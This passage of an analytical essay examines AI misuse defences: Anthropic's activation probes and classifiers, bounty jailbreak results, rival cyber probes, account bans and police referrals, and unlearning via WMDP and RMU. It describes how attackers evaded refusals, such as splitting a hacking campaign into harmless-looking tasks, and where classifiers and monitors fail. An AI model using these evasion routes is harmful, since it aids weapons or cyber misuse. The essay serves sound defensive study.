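The probe has to score every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges share the same innocent opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 percent for that opening. The team therefore weighted each position in proportion to e^(*z*/*τ*), where *z* is the probe's current score before conversion to a probability and *τ* is a constant. This gives most of the weight in training to positions that already look suspicious and very little to the innocent opening. The team also averaged scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not cause an exchange to be flagged.

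On a fixed set of about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The separate classifiers shared more mistakes with each other than with the probe, so combining the probe with a separate classifier caught more than either did alone. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and escalates about 5.5 percent of them. The system then judges each escalated exchange by adding 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the Haiku classifier's score.

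| System | Cost of classifiers (input and output pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-team attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output pair | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here is one that answered more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Anthropic revised the rewards and replaced four of the questions partway through the series, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The counts are also small. The final system had one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. The original pair's rate would have produced between three and four in that many attempts, and the two-stage system's rate one or two. The result is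 encouraging, but it hardly shows that the final system is harder to jailbreak than the two-stage system.

The often-quoted 40-fold saving in compute compares the final system with the exchange classifier alone, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the original pair, the saving is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1 percent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, which is low enough to leave it on for everybody.

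The refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic compares this rate with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points. But its rebuilt version of the original pair had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent, and both intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one. The clearest benefit of the probes is therefore that they reduce the computation needed.

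Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. According to the abstract by Cunningham and colleagues, "no attack on this system successfully elicited responses to all eight target queries" that were "comparable in detail to an undefended model". In the body of the paper, "comparable" means at least half the detail.

### Most blocks will be mistakes

Dangerous requests are so rare that even an excellent classifier that refuses only 0.05 percent of requests will mostly block harmless ones.

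Suppose that Claude handles 100 million exchanges and the system blocks 0.05 percent of them, which makes 50,000. Suppose also that 100 of the 100 million were truly dangerous and that the system caught every one. Then 100 of the 50,000 blocks were correct, or 0.2 percent, and the other 499 in every 500 fell on somebody harmless. (The number of dangerous exchanges is invented. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure, and the companies may not know it either.)

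The share of correct blocks is *πs*/*f*, where *π* is the share of exchanges that are dangerous, *s* is the fraction of those that the system catches, and *f* is the share of all exchanges that it blocks. Here that is 0.000001 × 1/0.0005, or 0.2 percent. Since the system already catches every dangerous exchange (*s* = 1), this share would rise only if the system blocked fewer harmless exchanges or if more of the traffic were dangerous. With 1,000 dangerous exchanges instead of 100, the share of correct blocks would still be only 2 percent.

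This is tolerable for automatic blocking. The system wrongly blocks one exchange in 2,000, but most of the people affected lose only one answer, and it stops all 100 dangerous exchanges. The trade-off is worse if the same people are blocked repeatedly, as biologists may well be, and better if a mistaken block harms the user less.

Human review of 50,000 blocks, at five minutes each, would take one person about 4,200 hours, which is more than two years of full-time work. Only one file in 500 would be a real case, so it would be hard to stay alert. A block on its own is also very weak grounds for suspending an account, let alone for calling the police. Further evidence has to narrow the pile first. If a second check passed on 1 percent of the harmless cases and 90 percent of the dangerous ones (again, invented rates), reviewers would face 589 cases, of which 90, or about 15 percent, would be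 real. They would never see the other ten dangerous cases. Repeated alarms from one account could serve as such a check.

The refusal rate also doesn't measure how many dangerous exchanges the system misses. A system that blocked 50,000 harmless exchanges and let all 100 dangerous ones through would have the same rate of 0.05 percent, so Anthropic needs red teams as well as traffic statistics.

### Attackers who adapt

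Hiding content from the classifier remains the most direct way round it, and other companies have met the same problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones, partly because averaging over the whole text dilutes the signal from a small harmful passage. The team therefore built a probe that picks out the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging. Passing the probe's uncertain cases, under a tenth of the total, to a full language model led to fewer errors than using either the probe or the model alone.

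Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite arguments that doing so may be impossible. Their probes read only the request, so the finding does not directly apply to a system that also reads the answer.

A newer probe from the company Reflection AI, described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), looks stronger. It has a running memory, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. The researchers also labelled each request, action or explanation separately instead of giving a whole conversation one label. The probe can therefore flag a harmful request, stop flagging while the model refuses, and start again if the model later complies. The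 researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5 percent of a set of deliberately difficult harmless conversations. At that setting, it caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, while a separate language model reading the text caught 72.7 percent.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that the security firm Gray Swan had made on Reflection's model, and estimated that the probe would have cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. But attackers in a replay cannot adapt to the probe. The estimate also counts an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point before the response ended, even if a user might already have read part of the answer.

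### Questions that a vaccine researcher would ask too

Seeing both sides of an exchange does not reveal the user's purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. When Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology, it launched the model with nearly all biology questions blocked and accepted that most of those blocks would be mistakes.

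These safeguards soon affected outside testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (June 2026) reports that Vals AI, a testing firm, got refusals on nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, triggered the safeguards on about 8 percent of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Both figures are far above the 0.05 percent measured on Sonnet 4.5's ordinary traffic.

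Anthropic softened the effect of a block by sending flagged requests to a less capable Claude model, so the user usually still gets an answer. Wrongly flagged requests then disrupt users less, and the developer can tolerate more of them. This works only while the weaker model cannot give much help with a weapon.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with expert advice, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, diversions to the weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Patients asking about lab results and doctors with clinical questions benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic's approach for professionals in those fields is to verify their identity and give them looser safeguards, as OpenAI does for cyber defenders.

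### Harm that nobody wrote a rule for

Training a classifier on rules about CBRN weapons does not teach it to flag a fraud scheme, or a kind of weapon that the rule writers did not anticipate. Extending the rules is quick once somebody has noticed the gap. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude review its own conversations to help find such gaps. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind, and how urgently a person should review it. The conversation is already in the computer's memory, so the review takes little extra computation.

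At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, which will have its own blind spots. A 1 percent rate would also flag about a million harmless conversations in 100 million, so self-assessment depends on its priority scores to make human review manageable. It also happens too late to stop the answer being assessed. However, Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. A jailbreak that misleads Claude into answering might also mislead its assessment, which is a reason to use self-assessment alongside the separate classifiers rather than in place of them.

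### After the test, and outside the system

Fable 5 also faced a new jailbreak technique after its release. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the technique prompted US export controls and that the model came back in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocks it "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic could evidently block the technique once it knew about it, but the 99% figure applies only to that technique. Anthropic has since opened a bounty programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It has also proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe severity.

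Classifiers also protect only the traffic that passes through them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had run without its bioweapon classifiers for 11 months on one channel, covering 133 million exchanges with contractors. This gap and the software fault in the 2025 bounty test suggest that developers should check where their classifiers are running as carefully as they test how well they work. Cunningham and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their own development work, in which ordinary infrastructure bugs sometimes had the same effect as a jailbreak.

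Users of an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers. They can also leave out a probe, which is separate software and does not change the knowledge in the model.

### What "no universal jailbreak found" establishes

The claim about Constitutional Classifiers++ covers one system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight CBRN questions and the participants in a bounty programme, who could earn up to $35,000. Anthropic gave them practice questions with the grading checklists, which a real attacker would not have. The result is good evidence that people of that skill could not easily find a single method that worked on all eight questions in 1,736 hours.

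This result does not establish that the system blocked all the dangerous information. After 30 hours of work, one participant found an attack that got answers to at least six of the eight questions. Whether this counts as a universal jailbreak depends partly on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues define the term in a footnote as a strategy that consistently works on "a majority of target queries", and six of eight is a majority. The headline finding of no universal jailbreak uses the stricter requirement of all eight. For a weapons project, the difference matters only if the attacker cannot get the missing answers elsewhere.

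Testers' skill may matter more than the hours they spend. In the bounty test of the two-stage system, nobody found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The published figures for the final system come from bounty participants, so they don't show whether such experts could find a universal jailbreak for it.

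Karnofsky's malicious actor has six months, or about 1,000 hours of full-time work. The whole red-teaming effort took fewer hours than two such people would have, though most of the testers were probably better at jailbreaking than the actor would be. Such an actor would probably not have got usable answers to all eight questions from Sonnet 4.5 if they worked alone and had no published jailbreak to copy. The closest evidence on how the classifiers would fare against an expert with automated tools is the record of the two-stage system, which experts beat.

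## Account monitoring, bans and reports to the police

Account-level monitoring can lead to a ban or an investigation even after an expert has got past the refusals and classifiers and obtained an answer. It uses the developer's record of which account sent the requests, what else that account sent that week and how often it was flagged.

Account monitoring can also find misuse that no single exchange reveals, such as a harmful project split into innocent-looking questions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes hierarchical summarisation, which condenses individual interactions into summaries and then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across the account. Anthropic's investigators also compare an account's activity with typical usage, since a sudden spike may indicate abuse. They check what they find against outside material such as code repositories and hacker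 forums.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much larger operation, built around a website of copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index favourable to Russia. OpenAI banned the whole cluster of accounts. A request to write one of those posts would probably have looked like ordinary marketing work.

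OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the usual sequence for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then review it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the same person's other accounts, and tries to stop the person opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases further, and notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

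### How OpenAI cuts off an API customer

If one user of a product built on OpenAI's API asks about pathogens, banning the business behind it punishes all its other users. In its guide for API developers, OpenAI describes a graded response. It sorts requests by risk, and if an organisation repeatedly reaches the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. (The guide refers to GPT-5, but its sample code calls a later model, so the procedure presumably still applies.)

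Customers can reduce the risk of a collective ban by attaching a safety identifier, a stable code for the end user, to each request. OpenAI recommends creating the code by hashing the user's email address or ID, so that it carries no personal details. If a user looks suspicious, OpenAI may hold back the reply while it runs extra checks, and send nothing if those checks fail. After a high-confidence violation, it blocks the identifier completely. OpenAI's guide currently lists risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry as grounds for restricting or blocking a user.

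OpenAI recommends the identifiers but doesn't require them, and they don't carry over between its text and image services unless the customer sends the same code to each. Part of the enforcement therefore depends on customer companies that never made the safety commitment. OpenAI also relies on them to stop a blocked person from signing up again under a new name.

Seven days is a long time for an attacker with a working jailbreak, who could ask all the questions for a weapons project in an afternoon. But OpenAI can still block individual exchanges during that time, and the delay makes sense for an honest business that needs to find one bad customer. The delay makes much less sense if the business itself is the attacker, because the attacker then learns from the warning email that OpenAI has noticed.

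OpenAI set GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of possibly dangerous cyber requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher-risk. Its monitoring systems also consider more context when reviewing these users. In the announcement, OpenAI did not give its criteria for this assessment or explain how an account could return to normal treatment.

Developers can also vet users and give those who pass access to abilities that are restricted for others. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first and then, through Daybreak Blue, to more defenders. It has a similar programme for the life sciences. Vetting gives the developer information about users that it would otherwise have to infer from their requests. It also makes a ban harder to evade, because a verified identity is harder to replace than an email address. However, a dishonest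 insider, or a thief who takes over a vetted account, faces the weakest restrictions, so these accounts probably need closer monitoring than ordinary ones.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per intrusion. The group got past Claude's refusals by splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own and by misrepresenting its purpose.

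Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It later said it had expanded its detection and built better classifiers.

Monitoring detected the attack after refusals had failed to stop it, but too late for the organisations that the group had already entered. At the peak of the attack, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second. An investigation that takes days can limit the damage from such a fast attack but can hardly prevent it. The attacker was far more capable than the graduate with $50,000 in Karnofsky's example, so the case is weak evidence about how well monitoring would work against a novice.

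### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Police put the number of injured at about 25 (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

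O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". According to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the shooting.

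People inside the company seem to have disagreed about the decision. The law firm Edelson, an interested party, writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some wanted to alert the police and that the leadership decided against it. Edelson also cites OpenAI's concern that too many referrals could lead to officers arriving unannounced and distressing a young person.

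The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for finding repeat offenders had missed. O'Leary's letter doesn't say when she used that account.

OpenAI therefore detected the danger eight months in advance, and the failure came afterwards. A rule that requires a threat to be imminent will tend to miss people who are still months away from acting. Dropping that requirement would catch more of them, but also many others who write about violence and never commit any. Outsiders cannot judge whether the reviewers made a reasonable decision, because the chats aren't public. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general said the company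 would not hand over the conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had loosened the referral criteria it used when it banned the account, and no longer required a user to have mentioned a target, a method and a time. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which automated systems raise an alarm. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The premier of British Columbia called the apology necessary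 but "grossly insufficient".

On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It also said ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone keeps fixating on violence. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026) adds that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish how many of the referrals led to arrests, which countries they went to, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

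One case that OpenAI cited concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life. It may also have cost a man nearly two months of freedom over things he would never have done. (He left custody on 13 August, so OpenAI must have made this referral before July, and the count of 200 does not include it.)

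### Whether bans can make up for jailbreaks

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, Greenblatt (2024) argued that a developer offering a model through an API could accept that it can be jailbroken and rely on catching the people who do it. His plan for biology would give most users a model without dangerous knowledge, and give those who need that knowledge a second, closely monitored model. An attacker would have to repeatedly jailbreak the second model and fool several monitoring models, and each failure would risk a ban and perhaps a criminal investigation.

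Suppose that monitors catch each harmful request with probability *d*, independently of the others, and that a weapons project needs *n* requests. The user can finish the project undetected only if the monitors miss every request, so the probability of catching the user before then is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*. Greenblatt takes *d* to be 5 percent and *n* to be 100, which gives 99.4 percent.

The result depends heavily on *n*. With 20 requests, the probability of catching the user falls to 64 percent, and with ten it is 40 percent. Greenblatt assumed that a model would help by giving the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, which would take hundreds of requests or more. He mentioned the possibility that between one and 30 really good answers might be enough, but doubted that this would help an attacker much. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a better adviser may need fewer questions.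 (Agents complicate the count. A person can give an agent one instruction and leave it to work for hours, but the monitors can read every step it takes.)

His assumptions about cybercrime look more dated. He suggested that keeping harmful requests under 100,000 might be enough to keep damage under $100 million. That works out to about $1,000 of damage per request, on the assumption that models would mostly make existing hackers' labour cheaper. OpenAI now judges that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A single such attack could do far more than $1,000 of damage.

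The assumption that each request has an independent chance of being caught is also weak. If an attacker finds a disguise that the monitors never see through, making more requests doesn't raise the risk of being caught. Greenblatt answers that attackers can't find such a disguise by trial and error if they lose their accounts while searching. However, they can practise on open-weight models, and he would let red teams do the same.

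Even if detections are independent, bans work only if accounts are hard to replace. At a 5 percent detection rate, 100 requests lead to about five bans. That would probably stop someone who has to show a passport for each new account, but probably not someone who needs only a new email address. Greenblatt concedes that, for cybercrime, a developer might be unable to ban people effectively without identity checks. The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case supports this concern, as does OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after earlier enforcement.

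The developer also has to respond before the harm occurs. This seems plausible for biological weapons, because turning advice into a weapon takes laboratory work, and a ten-day investigation could well finish before that work does. But a ban alone would not be enough, since the user keeps the answers, so somebody also has to find the user. Cyberattacks may cause harm within hours, as could have happened to some of the organisations in the espionage case.

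The more attackers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will succeed. If 200 people tried and the monitors had a 99.4 percent chance of catching each one, the probability of at least one success would be about 70 percent. Greenblatt proposes that the developer shut down the biology service, or make its monitoring much more reliable, if more than three FBI investigations into attempted bioweapons are open at once. This rule is sensible, but it depends on the company's willingness to withdraw a product that most customers are using honestly.

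Some of those customers might already have left. A commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined a student of vaccines who accidentally triggers the monitoring, gets a temporary ban, and moves to a competitor with looser rules, perhaps paying more for it. Developers would then have a commercial reason to ban fewer users. Malicious users can move too, and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly disrupting groups that appeared to use several companies' models.

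A developer meets its safety commitment even if an attacker it has banned gets the same advice from another developer's model. But the ban makes the public safer only if that other model is weaker or its developer also bans attackers. If developers shared information about banned users, those users would find it harder to switch to another model, but sharing would further reduce their privacy.

### Context that the model does not have

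Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely much less on the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024), they argue that whether an output causes harm usually depends on circumstances the model has no information about. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with a link to a malicious page. The model that writes the email isn't given the page, so it could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are also about general bioengineering. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

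McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads, while work on frontier AI typically considers the model apart from any application. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some measures do make sense at the level of the model, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

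Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions themselves, among them child sexual abuse material, which is harmful no matter what anyone does with it. This may help to explain a large difference in OpenAI's reporting. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child exploitation cases, in the first half of 2026. It made a little over 200 referrals about possible violence in the following quarter. The first kind of case may turn on an image that matches a known one, while the second requires someone to judge what a person intends to do. (The two problems may also differ in how common they are.)

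Account-level information provides some of the missing context. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that an account with hundreds of queries is easier to judge than each query on its own, and that investigators can use a later attack as evidence of what the user intended. Vetting adds the user's identity and profession. OpenAI's reviewers had more than one message in June 2025 and still had to guess. A developer can't see whether the user has a laboratory, owns a gun or put a malicious link in the email. The police can often find out such facts, which is a reason to refer some cases before the developer is sure.

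I think the argument is therefore right about single exchanges and only partly right about accounts.

### Privacy, missing records and wrongful bans

To monitor accounts, developers have to keep people's conversations for a while and sometimes have staff read them. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access. It also has a model write "safety summaries" that carry context forward, which it describes as narrow in scope, kept for a limited time and used only for serious safety concerns. Greenblatt would redact some user information, but he also suggests telling users that queries to powerful models aren't private. That would be hard on people who ask a chatbot about an illness or a marriage. Governments can also obtain stored conversations. In the first half of 2026, they sent OpenAI 146 requests for content, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests.

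Some business customers have agreements under which the developer doesn't retain their data. Classifiers can still screen their exchanges as they happen, and the developer could perhaps keep a count of alarms without the text. But investigators can't later see what led up to an alarm or work out what an attacker learned. A developer that relies on account monitoring to meet its commitment ought to disclose how much of its traffic the monitoring doesn't cover. It might also reserve its most dangerous capabilities for customers who accept retention or go through vetting.

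Repeated misuse is easy to catch because each request is another chance of an alarm, but this also makes false alarms more likely for honest heavy users. Greenblatt's monitors would send 0.1 percent of harmless requests to a human. If alarms were independent, a biologist who makes 1,000 requests a year would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm, and specialists in virology would surely get more than average. Reviewers should dismiss most of these alarms, but some will lead to a mistaken ban.

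Appeals matter because innocent users can be banned by mistake. ChatGPT users can appeal, but OpenAI's API guide says that the company "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so a mistaken block through the API may be permanent for that user. The evidence required for each measure should increase with the harm it could do to an innocent person. A delayed reply wastes a few seconds, but someone who is banned may lose their work, and a police visit can do much more harm.

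### Measures for a commitment

A developer that counts monitoring and bans towards its safety commitment should be able to say what share of misuse it detects. It can't measure this from real traffic, because it doesn't know about the misuse it missed, but it can have testers pose as attackers. Greenblatt suggests a red team of biology and AI experts who attempt about 50 varied requests, with the developer passing only if it is very likely to catch them. The test needs many separate attackers, because a developer that caught 30 out of 30 could still be missing one in ten.

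It should also measure the time to detection, from the first harmful request to the first alarm, and the time to response, from that alarm to a ban or a referral. Averages would be misleading, since an attacker needs only one slow case. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic's investigation and bans took ten days from detection. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the first account in June 2025 but did not contact the police until after the shooting eight months later, so the time to response depends on whether the commitment requires a ban or a referral.

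The last measure is how much harm a user could do before the response. The total number of useful harmful answers is roughly the number the user can still get per day, multiplied by the number of days it takes to detect the user and then respond. At an invented rate of ten answers a day, a user who is stopped after three days has 30 answers, more than the 20 assumed earlier for a weapons project. For an agent that makes several requests per second, three days would be far too long.

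Neither company has published what share of real attackers it detects. OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, that will cover how effective its safeguards are. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not specified which metrics the report will contain.

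## Removing dangerous knowledge after training

Refusals, classifiers and bans leave dangerous knowledge in the model. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge from a trained model, so that a jailbreak can't elicit it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method, RMU, that lowers a model's score on that test. Other researchers have since used both to study how much knowledge unlearning actually removes.

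### A test built from proxies

In early 2024 developers mostly kept their tests for dangerous abilities private, and each test covered only a few routes to harm, so outside researchers had little to test safeguards against. A public list of the most dangerous facts would have solved that problem but also helped attackers. Li and colleagues therefore based the questions in WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) on knowledge that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it.

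The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote them after working out what an attacker would need to know at each stage of an attack, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The work cost more than $200,000. Most of the questions concern offensive knowledge, because removing knowledge of biosafety procedures would make a model less useful without making it safer.

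Removing proxy knowledge is useful only if it also removes the more dangerous knowledge it stands in for. Li and colleagues could partly check this with 122 biology questions they had removed from the benchmark as too sensitive to publish. A model's accuracy on these private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

The biology questions mainly test knowledge, while many of the cybersecurity questions also require a model to reason about code or interpret data such as network packets. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may still be harmless, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of a weapons project. They considered a low score more informative, because a model that gets the questions wrong probably lacks the knowledge. That inference is reasonable for an unaltered model, but a model trained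 specifically to score lower may still have the knowledge without showing it.

### How RMU works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces activations, the lists of numbers that probes read. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains a model to produce useless activations on dangerous text and its usual activations on all other text.

Let *h*(*t*) be the activations for token *t* at one chosen layer of the model in training, and *h*₀(*t*) the activations at the same layer of a frozen copy of the original. Before training, the developer draws a random direction *u*, a list of numbers with a total length of 1, and keeps it fixed. The method then minimises a loss with two terms:

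forget loss = (1/*L*_f) Σₜ ‖*h*(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖², averaged over dangerous texts

retain loss = (1/*L*_r) Σₜ ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖², averaged over ordinary texts

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

Here *L*_f and *L*_r are the numbers of tokens in each text, and the double bars with the exponent mean squared distance. The forget loss pulls the activations for every dangerous text towards the same meaningless point, *c*·*u*. The retain loss holds the activations for ordinary text where they were, and the constant *α* sets the weight of this loss. An earlier version steered the activations in a "novice-like" direction, but the team then found that the direction made no difference. The method worked by making the activations so large that later layers could not process them.

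For the dangerous texts, the team used passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub and the biology papers that the WMDP questions were based on. For the ordinary texts, it used Wikipedia instead of the harmless biology and computing texts it had also collected, because training on texts similar to the dangerous ones risked reteaching the model what it was supposed to forget. RMU worked better when the two sets were clearly different. As a result, the retain loss did little to protect knowledge of harmless virology. The team did not try to unlearn chemistry because it was unsure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

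### The scores before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Random guessing would score 25 percent on every test below.

| Test (percent correct, before → after) | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
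| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

These percentages include lucky guesses. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random from four options on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* is (score − 0.25)/0.75. By this rough estimate, the share of biology questions Zephyr could answer fell from about 52 percent to 8 percent, and Yi's fell from 67 percent to 8 percent. The cybersecurity result is less impressive than it looks, because Zephyr could answer only about a quarter of those questions before the removal.

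General ability fell by one or two points, far less than with the older methods the team tried on Zephyr. One of these, SCRUB, cut the MMLU score by seven points, and the model still scored 43.8 percent on WMDP biology. But an average over dozens of subjects hides damage to any one of them. After RMU, Zephyr and Yi did about as well as guessing on MMLU's virology questions, which cover introductory material that a nursing student might ask about. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU unlearns too much.

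### Absent or only hidden

Li and colleagues looked for signs that the knowledge remained in the unlearned model. Linear probes trained on its activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated jailbreak that had worked on the original Yi model within 50 steps produced gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, though the team tried only one question each from biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that RMU does more than mask the knowledge.

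Elsewhere in the paper they are less confident, and allow that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers. When they trained an unlearned model further on the hacking texts, its cybersecurity score recovered. The knowledge may only have been obscured, or the texts may have taught it to the model again.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that avoids this ambiguity. They first define what it means to remove a fact completely. Suppose the answer to "When was the World Health Organization founded?" were 1949 instead of 1948, and the model had learned that. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between that world and ours. In symbols, *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, where *Y* is the answer, *θ* is the original weights,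 *U*(*θ*) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Their test estimates this indirectly, using facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the dates of unrelated events. The researchers unlearn all the facts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them, and ask it about the remaining fifth. The model isn't retrained on those answers, so if it gets them right, they must have stayed in the weights.

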